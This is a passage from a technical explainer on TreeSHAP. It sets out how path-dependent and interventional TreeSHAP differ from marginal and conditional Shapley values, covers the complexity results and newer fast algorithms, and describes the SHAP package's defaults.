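The algorithm's result therefore depends on where the known features are on a path. If they are all above the absent features, the cover shares condition on them, and the leaf gets roughly its conditional weight. The weight is only approximate for a continuous feature because the shares condition on income being above a threshold of \$50,000, for example, and not on its exact value of \$52,000. If the known features are all below the absent ones, the cover shares do not depend on them, and the leaf gets its marginal weight. Most coalitions in a deep tree have known features in both positions.

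If all the features are independent, the order of the splits makes no difference, and TreeSHAP agrees with both the marginal and the conditional Shapley values. The agreement is only approximate in practice because the covers come from a finite sample. At a node with 20 training rows, the estimated share of rows going to one child has a standard error of 11 percentage points if the true share is 50%.

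Filom and colleagues prove that, when features are dependent, both the marginal credits and the TreeSHAP credits are constant within each cell of the grid formed by extending every split in a tree across the whole input space. They also prove that the marginal credits are linear in the probabilities of the cells, while the TreeSHAP credits depend on the estimated probabilities of the leaves and can contain ratios of them, such as the share of rows at a parent node that go down one branch. The tree often doesn't store enough information to recover the cell probabilities, since a single leaf can cover several cells.

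Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*. For some distributions and trees, TreeSHAP does not converge to the marginal Shapley values, even with unlimited data for computing the covers.

### Cover is not always a number of rows

So far, cover has meant a count of training rows, but in XGBoost, a widely used library for gradient-boosted trees, it is the sum of the second-order gradients of the training data at a node, according to Debian's copy of the manual page for XGBoost's tree-plotting function (*xgb.plot.tree.Rd*). A second-order gradient, or *hessian*, measures how sharply the training loss curves as the prediction for a row changes. XGBoost's developer documentation calls the stored quantity `sum_hess` and describes it as a measure of data coverage.

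With squared-error loss, every row has a hessian of 1, so cover is the number of rows. With the logistic loss commonly used for yes-or-no outcomes, a row's hessian is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability predicted by the trees built so far. In the Stack Overflow question *how is xgboost cover calculated*, dataShrimp asked why a model trained on 6,513 rows had a cover of only 1,628.25 at the root of its first tree. Before that tree was built, every row had a predicted probability of 0.5 and so a hessian of 0.25, which gives a cover of 6,513 × 0.25 = 1,628.25.

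This makes no difference to TreeSHAP in the first tree, because a constant factor cancels in the cover shares. In later trees, rows with predicted probabilities near 0 or 1 count for less. Suppose a later tree splits the rows into two equal halves, with predicted probabilities of 0.5 in one and 0.9 in the other. The hessians per row are 0.25 and 0.09, so the cover shares are 74% and 26% instead of 50% each.

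The worth of the empty coalition is then a weighted average of the tree's outputs over the training data, so the credits no longer add up exactly to the prediction minus the ordinary average prediction. The agreement under independence can also fail, and more data may not restore it, because features that are independent in the data may become dependent when the rows are weighted unequally.

### The objection that TreeSHAP is not exact

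*TreeSHAP is not exact*, the title of a 2019 GitHub thread, became a common way of stating the problem. In the thread, a reader of a textbook on interpretable machine learning objected to the book's claim that TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values and handles dependent features correctly. The reader built a dataset and a single-tree XGBoost model in which swapping the two features changed neither the joint distribution nor any prediction. By symmetry, the features should have had equal importance, but TreeSHAP gave them different values. TreeSHAP fails in the same way on the tree for $x_1x_2$ above.

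Whether TreeSHAP is exact depends on the target. Algorithm 2 returns the exact Shapley values of the game that Algorithm 1 defines, but the coalition worths in that game differ from the conditional expectations they are meant to estimate.

Algorithm 1 is a method that Jerome Friedman published in 2001 for computing *partial dependence*, which is another name for the marginal expectation. Another participant in the thread recognized it. Liu and colleagues point out that Friedman's method only approximates partial dependence and has the same inconsistency as TreeSHAP. In the tree that splits on $x_1$ first, it gives 0.8 for $x_1$ alone, while the partial dependence is 0.5. The participant's conclusion that TreeSHAP computes marginal expectations and calls them conditional is therefore too strong.

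Lundberg replied that the thread had raised "great points" and that he was working on documenting the issues better. He gave a different defence in an email to Sundararajan and Najmi, who had found the 2018 paper unclear about its assumptions. He told them that the implicit assumption is that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

For the tree that splits on $x_1$ first, this description holds under a made-up distribution in which the features are independent, $x_1 = 1$ with probability 0.5, and $x_2 = 1$ with probability 0.8. The conditional expectations under that distribution are exactly TreeSHAP's worths. In the real data, however, $x_2$ is 1 only half the time, so the credits are conditional Shapley values for the made-up distribution and not for the real one.

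For other trees, no such distribution exists. An example is $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$ with the original data and a tree that splits on $x_1$ and then on $x_2$ in both branches. When $x_1$ is known, TreeSHAP uses a probability of 0.8 for $x_2 = 1$ if $x_1 = 1$ and 0.2 if $x_1 = 0$, which requires the features to be dependent. When $x_2$ is known, it uses a probability of 0.5 for $x_1 = 1$ whatever the value of $x_2$, which requires them to be independent. No distribution satisfies both requirements, so the worths, though well defined, are not the conditional expectations of this model under any distribution.

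*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) gives another, more general reason to doubt that a fast algorithm could compute the conditional target exactly. It proves that computing conditional Shapley values is #P-hard when the distribution is the training data, even if the model just returns the value of one feature. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. A method that solved every case in polynomial time would prove that P = NP, which is an open question.

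They also proved that the problem is easy for trees if the features are independent. TreeSHAP computes its intended quantity in that case, so its speed there is unsurprising.

### How far off it is in experiments

Aas and colleagues measured the error in simulations where they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. They trained XGBoost models on data generated from sums of step functions, each depending on one feature, and varied the feature distribution. They had expected TreeSHAP to handle dependence better than KernelSHAP.

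With three features, TreeSHAP was slightly better than KernelSHAP for two of the distributions and worse for the third, in which the data formed two clusters. With ten normally distributed features, TreeSHAP was slightly better at low and moderate correlations but worse at high ones. With ten skewed and heavy-tailed features, the mean absolute errors were 1.181 for TreeSHAP and 1.182 for KernelSHAP, compared with 0.199 for the best method that modelled the dependence between features.

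These results show that TreeSHAP estimates the conditional Shapley values poorly in such settings, but not that it is close to the marginal ones, because two methods can be equally far from a target on average and still disagree with each other. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) also takes the conditional values as its target and finds TreeSHAP highly biased when features are dependent.

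The size of the error probably depends on how the trees were grown. In another thread, *TreeSHAP for conditional expectations of variable subsets* on GitHub, a user reported early attempts to repeat the step-function experiments of Aas and colleagues with other kinds of tree model. TreeSHAP seemed somewhat more accurate for random forests than for XGBoost, and more accurate still for forests with extra randomness in their splits, though not as accurate as a method that models the features as normally distributed. These informal results fit the theory, because different training methods put different features near the root, and path-dependent TreeSHAP can account for a known feature's effect on an absent one only if the tree has split on the known feature higher up the path.

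## Interventional TreeSHAP and the cost of exact tree explanations

Path-dependent TreeSHAP can give features different credit in two trees that compute the same function. *Interventional TreeSHAP* avoids this by taking the values of absent features from a background dataset, as KernelSHAP does, but without sampling coalitions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) offered it as an option in its tree explainer. The option computes the marginal expectation over the background rows, so it keeps any dependence among the absent features, although the paper says it "enforces feature independence".

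Speed was the main reason to write an algorithm specifically for trees. One of the datasets Lundberg and colleagues used followed patients with chronic kidney disease and had 333 features. They estimated that low-variance explanations from a sampling method would have taken almost two days of processor time for it, and more than three years with interactions between features included.

The paper presents its algorithms without a full proof. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) gave the first full proof for the interventional version in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*.

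### One leaf and one background row

Because Shapley values are additive, we can treat each tree, leaf and background row as a separate game and combine the credits afterwards. For a leaf with value $\nu$ and a background row $b$, the worth of a coalition $S$ is $\nu$ if the hybrid input $(x_S, b_{\bar S})$ reaches the leaf, and 0 otherwise.

At each split on the path to the leaf, the explicand either stays on the path or leaves it, and so does the background row. There are four cases:

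- **Both stay.** The hybrid stays on the path whichever value it has, so the split doesn't matter.
- **Only the explicand stays.** The hybrid stays only if the feature is known. Put the feature in a set $K$.
- **Only the background row stays.** The hybrid stays only if the feature is absent. Put the feature in a set $A$.
- **Both leave.** No hybrid can reach the leaf, so the leaf gives no credit to any feature.

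A path can split on a feature twice, which may put that feature in both $K$ and $A$. No coalition can both include and exclude that feature, so the leaf again contributes no credit. Otherwise, a hybrid reaches the leaf exactly when $S$ contains all of $K$ and none of $A$. Features in neither set are null players, so we can drop them, and $K$ is then the only coalition that reaches the leaf.

Now let the features arrive in a random order. A feature in $K$ raises the worth by $\nu$ if it arrives after the rest of $K$ and before all of $A$. A feature in $A$ lowers the worth by $\nu$ if it arrives after all of $K$ and before the rest of $A$. If the sets contain $k$ and $a$ features, counting the orders gives

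$$
\phi_i =
\begin{cases}
\nu\,\dfrac{(k-1)!\,a!}{(k+a)!} & \text{if } i \in K,\\[2ex]
-\nu\,\dfrac{k!\,(a-1)!}{(k+a)!} & \text{if } i \in A.
\end{cases}
$$

This formula replaces a sum over $2^{k+a}$ coalitions. If both sets contain features, the leaf's positive and negative credits add up to zero, so the leaf changes how credit is divided among features but not the total. If only $K$ contains features, the leaf is the one the explicand reaches, and its credits add up to $f(x)$. If only $A$ contains features, the leaf is the one the background row reaches, and its credits add up to $-f(b)$. The total over all leaves is therefore $f(x) - f(b)$, as efficiency requires.

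The program finds the relevant leaves by sending the explicand $x$ and the background row $b$ down the tree together. When both take the same branch, it follows that branch. When they take different branches, it follows $x$ if the split feature is already in $K$ and $b$ if the feature is already in $A$. If the feature is in neither set, it explores both branches, adding the feature to $K$ on $x$'s branch and to $A$ on $b$'s. It skips any branch where every leaf would give zero credit.

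Laberge and Pequignot extend the proof to an interaction measure and to categorical features stored as several binary columns, treating each feature's columns as one player. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) generalizes the algorithm to many more interaction measures.

### The AND tree, row by row

In the earlier example, the model returns 1 if two binary features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The explicand is $(1,1)$. Only one leaf has a non-zero value, and the explicand passes every split on the way to it, so $A$ is always empty. $K$ contains the features that are 0 in the background row.

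| Background row | Share of the data | Features in K | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.4 | x₁, x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0,1) | 0.1 | x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0.1 | x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0.4 | none | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0.3** | **0.3** |

These averages are the marginal Shapley values. A tree that splits on $x_2$ first has a leaf with the same two conditions, so it produces the same table. The path-dependent algorithm, by contrast, gave credits of 0.45 and 0.15 for one tree and 0.15 and 0.45 for the other.

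The negative credits matter when a tree contains a needless split, as in the earlier tree for $f(x) = x_1$ that splits on $x_2$ first. For the background row $(0,0)$, the leaf for $x_2 = 1$, $x_1 = 1$ has both features in $K$ and gives each a credit of 1/2. The leaf for $x_2 = 0$, $x_1 = 1$ has $x_1$ in $K$ and $x_2$ in $A$, so it gives them credits of 1/2 and −1/2. The totals are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the dummy feature $x_2$.

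This holds for every tree, because the credits are the exact Shapley values of a game in which each coalition's worth is the model's average output on hybrid inputs. The tree's structure affects only the running time. KernelSHAP would return the same credits if it used the same background rows and evaluated every coalition without dropping any features.

The credits are exact for the background rows supplied. If those rows are a sample, the background error is the same as KernelSHAP's.

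### The cost of a large background dataset

For one background row, Laberge and Pequignot's version takes a constant number of steps at each internal node and up to one step per feature at each leaf. They report that the SHAP package's version passes credits back up the tree, which makes its time proportional to the number of nodes. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, give a slightly higher figure for the package. To explain $n$ predictions with $m$ background rows, they put the time at order

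$$nmTLD,$$

where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the maximum depth. In both accounts, doubling the background dataset doubles the time. The original path-dependent algorithm takes time of order $nTLD^2$ and has no factor of $m$. With 1,000 background rows and trees of depth 6, the interventional version would therefore be very roughly $1000/6 \approx 170$ times slower.

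Later algorithms avoid a running time proportional to $n$ times $m$. Artjom Zern and colleagues published the first, PLTreeSHAP, in 2023. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) introduced a faster one, WOODELF, in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*. A background row affects a leaf's credits only through which splits it passes on the path to that leaf, so WOODELF records this as a string of bits, one per split, and counts how many rows have each string. It then computes the credits for each combination of an explicand's string and a row's string, averages over the rows' strings using the counts, and looks up the result for each explicand. WOODELF therefore reads the background dataset once instead of once per explicand.

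WOODELF can also run the path-dependent version by changing only the frequencies of the strings. It computes them by multiplying the cover shares along the path instead of counting rows. In the AND tree that splits on $x_1$ first, half of the training rows pass the first split and 80% of those pass the second. Multiplying these shares as if the splits were independent gives the row $(0,1)$ a frequency of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ instead of its true 0.1, and gives $(0,0)$ a frequency of 0.1 instead of 0.4. The other two kinds of row keep their true frequencies. With these frequencies, the credits in the table average to 0.45 and 0.15, the same values that path-dependent TreeSHAP gives.

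Nadel and Wettenstein tested WOODELF on a model of 100 trees of depth 6, using a network-intrusion dataset with about 3 million predictions to explain and 5 million background rows. They estimated that the SHAP package would take eight years. PLTreeSHAP took 44 minutes, and WOODELF took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU.

Deep trees are harder for these methods. At each split, three combinations of explicand and background row can lead to credit, so a path of depth $D$ has up to $3^D$ combinations. WOODELF-HD reduces this to about $2^D$, apart from a factor of $D^2$, because the credits when both inputs pass a split equal the sum of the credits when only the explicand passes and when only the background row passes. The table shows running times for models of 100 trees on a fraud-detection dataset, with 118,108 predictions to explain and 472,432 background rows.

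| Tree depth | SHAP package (estimated) | PLTreeSHAP | WOODELF | WOODELF-HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days | 186 seconds | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 12 | 97 days | 3.8 hours | 58 minutes | 104 seconds |
| 15 | 134 days | 12.8 hours (estimated) | 36 hours (estimated) | 285 seconds |
| 21 | 209 days | out of memory | out of memory | 3 hours |

The package's times are extrapolated from runs with ten background rows and assume that all 472,432 rows are used as background. Using a random sample of 1,000 would reduce the estimate for depth 6 from 33 days to less than two hours, but would introduce some sampling error. It is an open question whether any algorithm can avoid the factor of $nm$ while keeping the running time polynomial in depth.

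### Faster path-dependent algorithms and rounding errors

The running time of the original path-dependent algorithm grows with the square of the tree depth $D$, because it keeps a polynomial for each path and extracts the features' credits separately at every leaf. Linear TreeSHAP, which Peng Yu and colleagues published in 2022, reduces the factor of $D^2$ to $D$ by adding up the polynomials of many leaves and extracting credits from the sum. These polynomials may have different degrees, which would normally require different Shapley weights. The algorithm first brings them to the same degree by multiplying by powers of $(1+y)$. Each multiplication by $(1+y)$ is equivalent to adding a null player, so it doesn't change any feature's credit.

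Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, found that Linear TreeSHAP accumulates severe rounding errors. It stores each polynomial as its values at a fixed set of points, and recovering the coefficients requires inverting a matrix whose sensitivity to small errors grows exponentially with tree depth. At depth 20, the inversion can magnify relative errors more than 100,000 times. In their tests, Linear TreeSHAP's numerical error was up to $10^{15}$ times that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap.

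TreeGrad-Shap avoids the coefficients altogether. Instead of putting the features in a random order, suppose each arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, every other feature has already arrived with probability $t$, independently of the rest. With $z_j$ again standing for the product of feature $j$'s cover shares on the path, and $o_j$ for whether the explicand passes its splits (1 or 0), the leaf's credit to feature $i$ is

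$$\phi_i = \nu\,(o_i - z_i)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i}\left[(1-t)\,z_j + t\,o_j\right]dt,$$

where the product runs over the other features on the path.

With $d$ features on the path, the integrand is a polynomial of degree at most $d - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature takes a weighted average of a function's values at specific points, and it integrates such a polynomial exactly with $\lceil d/2 \rceil$ points. The AND tree has two features, so one point, $t = 1/2$, is enough. With $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = 0.8$, the credit for $x_1$ is $0.5 \times (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.45$, as before. Every factor in the product is between 0 and 1, so there are no large terms to cancel.

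The integral also gives the weights of the interventional version. Replace the cover shares with a single background row, so that $z_j$ is 1 if the row passes the splits on feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. For a feature $i$ in $K$, each other feature in $K$ contributes a factor of $t$ and each feature in $A$ a factor of $1 - t$. The integral is then

$$\int_0^1 t^{k-1}(1-t)^a\,dt = \frac{(k-1)!\,a!}{(k+a)!},$$

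which is Laberge and Pequignot's weight.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) use the same integral in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*. They found that evaluating it at eight points was enough at every depth they tried, because the remaining error was smaller than the rounding error of the output. On 12 XGBoost models, their program was 1.06 to 10.6 times faster than the library's existing TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.8. XGBoost has since adopted it. *QuadraSHAP* applies the integral to any model that is a sum of products of single-feature functions, including trees.

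A simple test for rounding errors is to check whether the credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. *QuadraSHAP* reports this test for random forests of depth 100 trained on four text datasets. The totals were off by about $10^9$ for the SHAP package's TreeSHAP, at least $10^{186}$ for Linear TreeSHAP, and at most $10^{-13}$ for QuadraSHAP. QuadraSHAP was also the fastest, taking 11 milliseconds per explanation for one of these forests, compared with 43 for Linear TreeSHAP and 341 for TreeSHAP.

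In tests by Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, TreeSHAP became unstable only beyond depth 32. Most boosted trees are much shallower, and XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6. For typical models, the newer algorithms are therefore useful for their speed. None of them changes the path-dependent game, so two equivalent trees can still get different credits, even if the credits are computed accurately.

### Which exact values a fast algorithm can compute

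Whether a fast exact algorithm exists depends on the model, the feature distribution and the choice of expectation. In this literature, "fast" means running in time polynomial in the size of the input.

If the features are independent, marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* proves that computing them and computing the model's average prediction are then equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. One direction follows from efficiency, the property that the Shapley values add up to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$. A program that computes them can therefore get $E[f(X)]$ by subtracting their sum from $f(x)$.

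The other direction follows from the random arrival times. At time $t$, each feature has the explicand's value with probability $t$ and a random value otherwise, and the features are still independent. The expected contribution of a feature arriving at time $t$ is therefore the difference between two average predictions under independent features. With $M$ features, computing these averages at only $\lceil M/2 \rceil$ times is enough to integrate this difference over $t$ exactly.

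For a tree with independent features, the average prediction is easy to compute. Each leaf corresponds to a range of values for each feature on its path, and the probability of reaching the leaf is the product of the probabilities of those ranges. The average prediction for a sum of trees is the sum of their averages. Nadel and Wettenstein mention that Marcelo Arenas and colleagues showed in 2021 that exact computation is also efficient for certain Boolean circuits.

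Logistic regression is an exception, because its average predicted probability is #P-hard to compute even with independent features, and so are the Shapley values of that probability. On the log-odds scale, though, it is a linear model, so its Shapley values are easy to compute. The scale also matters for boosted trees, because their log-odds are a sum of trees but their probabilities are not.

Additivity also fails when the output is a class label chosen by a vote among many trees. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that computing Shapley values is intractable for such ensembles and for several kinds of neural network, even in the baseline version, where absent features take their values from a single reference input. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives an algorithm for $k$ voting trees with independent features. The algorithm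 considers every combination of one path from each tree, so its running time grows exponentially with $k$.

When features are dependent, the choice of expectation can determine whether exact SHAP values can be computed quickly. The 2025 paper on the many Shapley values shows that marginal values remain computable in polynomial time for trees and sums of trees if the data come from a *hidden Markov model*, where each feature depends on an unobserved state and each state depends only on the one before. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* shows that conditional values are #P-hard even under naive Bayes distributions, where the features are independent once a single hidden class is known. Naive Bayes distributions are a simple special case of hidden Markov models, so both results apply to them.

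| Model output | Feature distribution | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model or sum of trees | independent | polynomial | polynomial |
| Probability from logistic regression | independent | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Class from a vote of many trees | independent | intractable | intractable |
| Linear model or sum of trees | rows of a dataset | polynomial | #P-hard |
| Linear model or sum of trees | hidden Markov model | polynomial | #P-hard |

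### Why dependence defeats the conditional version

The fourth row of the table is the usual situation for someone with a tree model and a dataset. For the marginal expectation, every background row counts for every coalition with the same weight, $1/m$. The game is therefore a sum of separate games, one per row, and interventional TreeSHAP solves each of them in turn. For the conditional expectation, the worth is

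$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_{r \text{ matches } S} f(r)}{\text{number of rows that match } S},$$

where a row $r$ matches $S$ if it has the explicand's values on all the features in $S$. The denominator depends on the coalition and on all the rows at once, so we can no longer split the game by row.

The source of the difficulty is visible in a special case, where the dataset contains the explicand and other rows that each differ from it in exactly two features. We can draw each feature as a point and each of these other rows as a line between the two features on which it differs. A coalition rules out a row if it contains at least one end of that row's line. The coalitions that rule out every row except the explicand are the *vertex covers* of the drawing, the sets of points that touch every line. Counting the vertex covers of an arbitrary drawing is #P-hard. An exact Shapley value has to add up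 the worths of all coalitions, and each worth depends on which lines the coalition covers.

This argument does not depend on the tree, and the problem is #P-hard even for the one-feature model mentioned earlier, which can be a tree with a single split. Therefore, unless P = NP, no correction could make path-dependent TreeSHAP exact for every tree and dataset in polynomial time.

This result concerns the worst case, and small problems are still manageable. With 15 features there are only 32,768 coalitions, and a program can find the matching rows for each. With continuous features, the explicand is often the only matching row. The conditional expectation under the raw data is then easy to compute but useless, because every coalition with at least one known feature has the worth $f(x)$ and all features get equal credit.

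## What the SHAP package computes by default

With default settings, most explainers in the SHAP package compute marginal Shapley values. TreeExplainer does so only if the user supplies a background dataset. Otherwise it runs the path-dependent algorithm, whose credits are generally neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values. None of the explainers below computes conditional Shapley values by default, although LinearExplainer can estimate them. The table describes version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026).

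| Explainer | How it calculates the credits | Values for absent features | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelExplainer | Regression on coalitions | Background rows | Marginal |
| PermutationExplainer | Sampled orders of arrival | Background rows | Marginal |
| ExactExplainer | Every coalition | Background rows | Marginal |
| TreeExplainer with background data | Interventional TreeSHAP | Background rows | Marginal |
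| TreeExplainer without background data | Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Cover shares | Neither, in general |
| LinearExplainer | Formula | Background means | Marginal |
| LinearExplainer with the Impute masker | Formula | Predictions from the known features | Conditional, if the features are normally distributed |
| DeepExplainer | Backward pass through the network | Background rows | Marginal, approximately |

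The first three differ only in how they handle coalitions. They converge to the same credits if they use the same background rows and enough evaluations, and if KernelExplainer's feature selection is off. ExactExplainer evaluates every coalition, and the SHAP documentation recommends it for models with fewer than about 15 features that differ from the background. "Exact" means only that it evaluates every coalition, so the credits still depend on the choice of background rows.

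PermutationExplainer adds the features in a random order and then in the reverse order, so any feature that comes before feature $i$ in one order comes after it in the other. If the model has no interactions among more than two features, feature $i$ is therefore credited with each of its interactions in exactly one of the two orders. Averaging the two orders gives it half of each interaction, which is its Shapley share, so one pass in each direction gives exact Shapley values. K-Dense (2026), in a third-party guide to version 0.52.0, recommends at least $2M + 1$ evaluations for $M$ features, which is enough for both passes.

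### What the maskers change

In most of these explainers, a component called a *masker* fills in the absent features. If the user passes a plain table of background data, the package normally wraps it in the Independent masker. Despite its name, this masker preserves the absent features' dependence on each other, as the marginal expectation requires, because it returns one hybrid input per background row.

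By default, the SHAP masker keeps at most 100 background rows and discards the rest at random. A user who passes 1,000 rows may get credits that depend on only 100 of them. In the earlier product example, this would raise the standard error of the marginal credit for $x_1$, which was 2.75, from about 0.05 to 0.14. To keep all the rows, the user has to build the masker by hand with a larger `max_samples`. Since version 0.52.0, the package has logged a message when it discards rows. KernelExplainer handles its data separately and only warns about large backgrounds, so its credits can differ slightly from those of another explainer given the same table.

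The Partition masker also takes absent values from background rows, so every coalition has the same worth as before, but it restricts the orders in which features can arrive. It groups the features into a hierarchy of clusters, and the members of a cluster have to arrive one directly after another. Averaging over the allowed orders gives *Owen values*, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups.

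For a model that multiplies three features, with an explicand of ones and a baseline of zeros, the last feature added raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the first two features form a cluster, the third cannot be added between them, which leaves four orders. The third feature comes last in two of these and each of the others comes last in one, so the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

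Clustering correlated features reduces the number of off-manifold inputs but doesn't eliminate them, because one member of a cluster can still be known while another is absent. It also reduces the computation needed for exact enumeration, and the documentation recommends ExactExplainer for up to about 100 features with the Partition masker. An older copy of the SHAP source code selects this masker automatically when a user passes a plain table and chooses the "partition" algorithm. In that version, choosing the algorithm also changes which values the program estimates.

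Only the Impute masker uses the known features to fill in the absent ones. The LinearExplainer documentation calls the result "the full conditional SHAP values". If the last two features in the earlier linear model (coefficients 1, 2 and 3) have a correlation of 0.5, switching to this masker changes their credits from 2 and 3 to 2.25 and 2.75.

The calculation assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, as SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* explains. For a linear model, only the conditional means of the absent features matter. Under a normal distribution, these means are linear in the known values, so the program needs only the means and covariances of the data. The credits are a fixed matrix multiplied by the differences between the explicand's values and the feature means. LinearExplainer estimates this matrix once, from 1,000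 samples by default, and can reuse it for every explicand.

If the features are not normally distributed, the Impute masker's credits can be far from the conditional Shapley values. Suppose $x_1$ has a standard normal distribution, $x_2 = x_1^2$, and the model is $f(x) = x_2$. The features have zero correlation, although $x_1$ determines $x_2$. The average prediction is 1. For the explicand $(2, 4)$, the expected prediction given either feature is 4, so the conditional Shapley values are 1.5 each. Because the correlation is zero, the Impute masker gives $x_1$ a credit of 0 and $x_2$ the full 3.

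### TreeExplainer's "auto" setting

TreeExplainer's `feature_perturbation` setting has defaulted to "auto" since version 0.47.0. According to the SHAP documentation, "auto" selects the interventional algorithm if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent algorithm otherwise. Two calls that differ only in whether they include background data can therefore produce different explanations of the same prediction.

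For the earlier AND tree that splits on $x_1$ first, `TreeExplainer(model)` gives path-dependent credits of 0.45 and 0.15, while `TreeExplainer(model, data=background)` gives 0.30 each if the background rows have the same proportions as the training data. Both explanations pass the package's check that the starting value and the credits add up to the model's output, so passing it doesn't show which algorithm ran.

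The choice of output can also force a switch to interventional mode. By default, TreeExplainer explains the trees' raw output, which for an XGBoost classifier is the log-odds. It can also explain probabilities or the log loss, but only in that mode. A user who explained log-odds without background data and now wants probabilities must add a background dataset, so the treatment of absent features changes along with the scale. To isolate the effect of the scale, they would need to recompute the log-odds explanation with the same dataset.

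Published descriptions of the default conflict because it depends on whether the caller provides a reference dataset. Laberge and Pequignot correctly describe the interventional algorithm as the default when the caller provides one. *A model explanation framework aligning shapley contributions and permutation feature importance*, a paper from Amazon, describes the path-dependent algorithm as the default, which is true only when the caller provides no reference dataset.

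### How the default and its justification changed

The path-dependent algorithm was the only option until 2019, when the package added the interventional one. Late that year, in the GitHub thread on whether TreeSHAP is exact, Lundberg wrote that SHAP used the interventional method "by default".

This was true only for users who supplied background data. In older SHAP documentation, the default is "interventional" with background data and "tree_path_dependent" without it. A personal notebook, *SHAP eda.ipynb*, shows an older version's message about switching to "tree_path_dependent" when the user built a TreeExplainer from the model alone. Version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, therefore named an existing rule. According to the documentation, requesting "interventional" without background data will cause an error in a future version. The notes for the 0.53.0 release candidate list no change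 to the SHAP default.

The justification for the computation has changed more than the computation itself. In the GitHub thread, Lundberg conceded that the 2017 paper's assumption of independent features is "never true in practice" and might look like a terrible approximation. But he argued that causal inference also gives reasons to break the dependence between features on purpose, and that these reasons do not require the features to be independent. He regretted leaving this point out of the 2017 paper and referred readers to Janzing and colleagues for a fuller account.

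Which justification one accepts determines whether the gap between a marginal credit and a conditional one is an error. It is an error if the target is the conditional expectation, but not if the target is the marginal expectation. The gap can be large when features are strongly dependent.

The option names reflect this change. An older copy of the SHAP source code for LinearExplainer contains a warning that the option "independent" has been renamed "interventional". In 2024, version 0.45.0 removed the `feature_dependence` parameter from TreeExplainer and LinearExplainer. Its replacement, `feature_perturbation`, is named for what the program does to the inputs rather than how the features relate to one another.

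In the same thread, Lundberg presented the marginal version as one reasonable choice in a trade-off between being "true to the model", which means never crediting a feature merely because it is correlated with another, and being "true to the data", which means never running the model on off-manifold inputs. If two features are perfectly correlated and the model uses only one, finding out which one by perturbing inputs requires going off the manifold. He was considering a short paper on the subject. *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, which he published with Chen and other colleagues in 2020, still describes the marginal expectation in the 2017 paper as a practical approximation to the conditional one.

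### Where the documentation matches the computation

The TreeExplainer page introduces the setting by saying that SHAP values "rely on conditional expectations". This is true of the 2017 definition, but unless the features are independent, it is false of what TreeExplainer computes in either mode. Chen and colleagues call the marginal version an "interventional conditional expectation" and write it as $E[f(x) \mid do(S)]$, where *do* means setting the features in $S$ instead of observing them. If the remark uses the term in this sense, it is true of the interventional mode, but a reader can't tell from it which expectation the program uses.

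For the interventional mode, the page says that the program handles dependence by "the rules dictated by causal inference" and cites Janzing and colleagues. Their paper supports the computation, since they conclude that unconditional expectations are the right way to drop features. But they also describe this conclusion as contradicting SHAP's theoretical justification, so the page combines a conditional definition with a paper that rejects it. The user supplies no causal graph, although the page's wording may suggest that the program uses information about real-world causes.

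The same page describes Tree SHAP as exact "under several different possible assumptions about feature dependence". In interventional mode, the credits are exact marginal Shapley values for the background rows that the program uses, with no assumption about dependence. In path-dependent mode, which runs when the user supplies no data, the credits are exact only for the game that the tree defines. For some trees, that game matches no feature distribution, so the page's claim is too strong for this mode.

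LinearExplainer's documentation gives both of Lundberg's justifications for the default formula. It first derives the formula by assuming that features are independent, and later explains that the formula deliberately breaks the dependence between them. Only the second justification is needed, because the credits are marginal Shapley values even if the features are dependent. The documentation also correctly states that the default credits only features that the model uses.

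### Defaults in other software

XGBoost and LightGBM can compute SHAP values without the SHAP package. Lundberg and colleagues reported in their 2018 paper that both libraries had merged the original TreeSHAP algorithm, so their built-in contributions follow the path-dependent definition. This is still true of XGBoost after its move to Quadrature-TreeSHAP. XGBoost's built-in contributions may therefore differ from those of a TreeExplainer with background data, although both are called SHAP values.

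With background data, the tree explainer should agree with KernelSHAP. *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, a tutorial for the Python library Alibi, confirms on an XGBoost model that the KernelSHAP values converge to the interventional TreeSHAP values.

The Python package shapiq, which also computes interactions between features, has a similar split. Its explainer for tree models is path-dependent by default and requires a reference dataset for the interventional mode. Unlike in SHAP, the user chooses the mode with a separate argument, so adding a dataset does not change the default. For other models on tabular data, the default is the marginal expectation, with baseline and conditional versions as alternatives. The marginal option can draw absent features either together from whole rows or separately from each column. These two methods can give different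 credits, as the removal-firm example showed.

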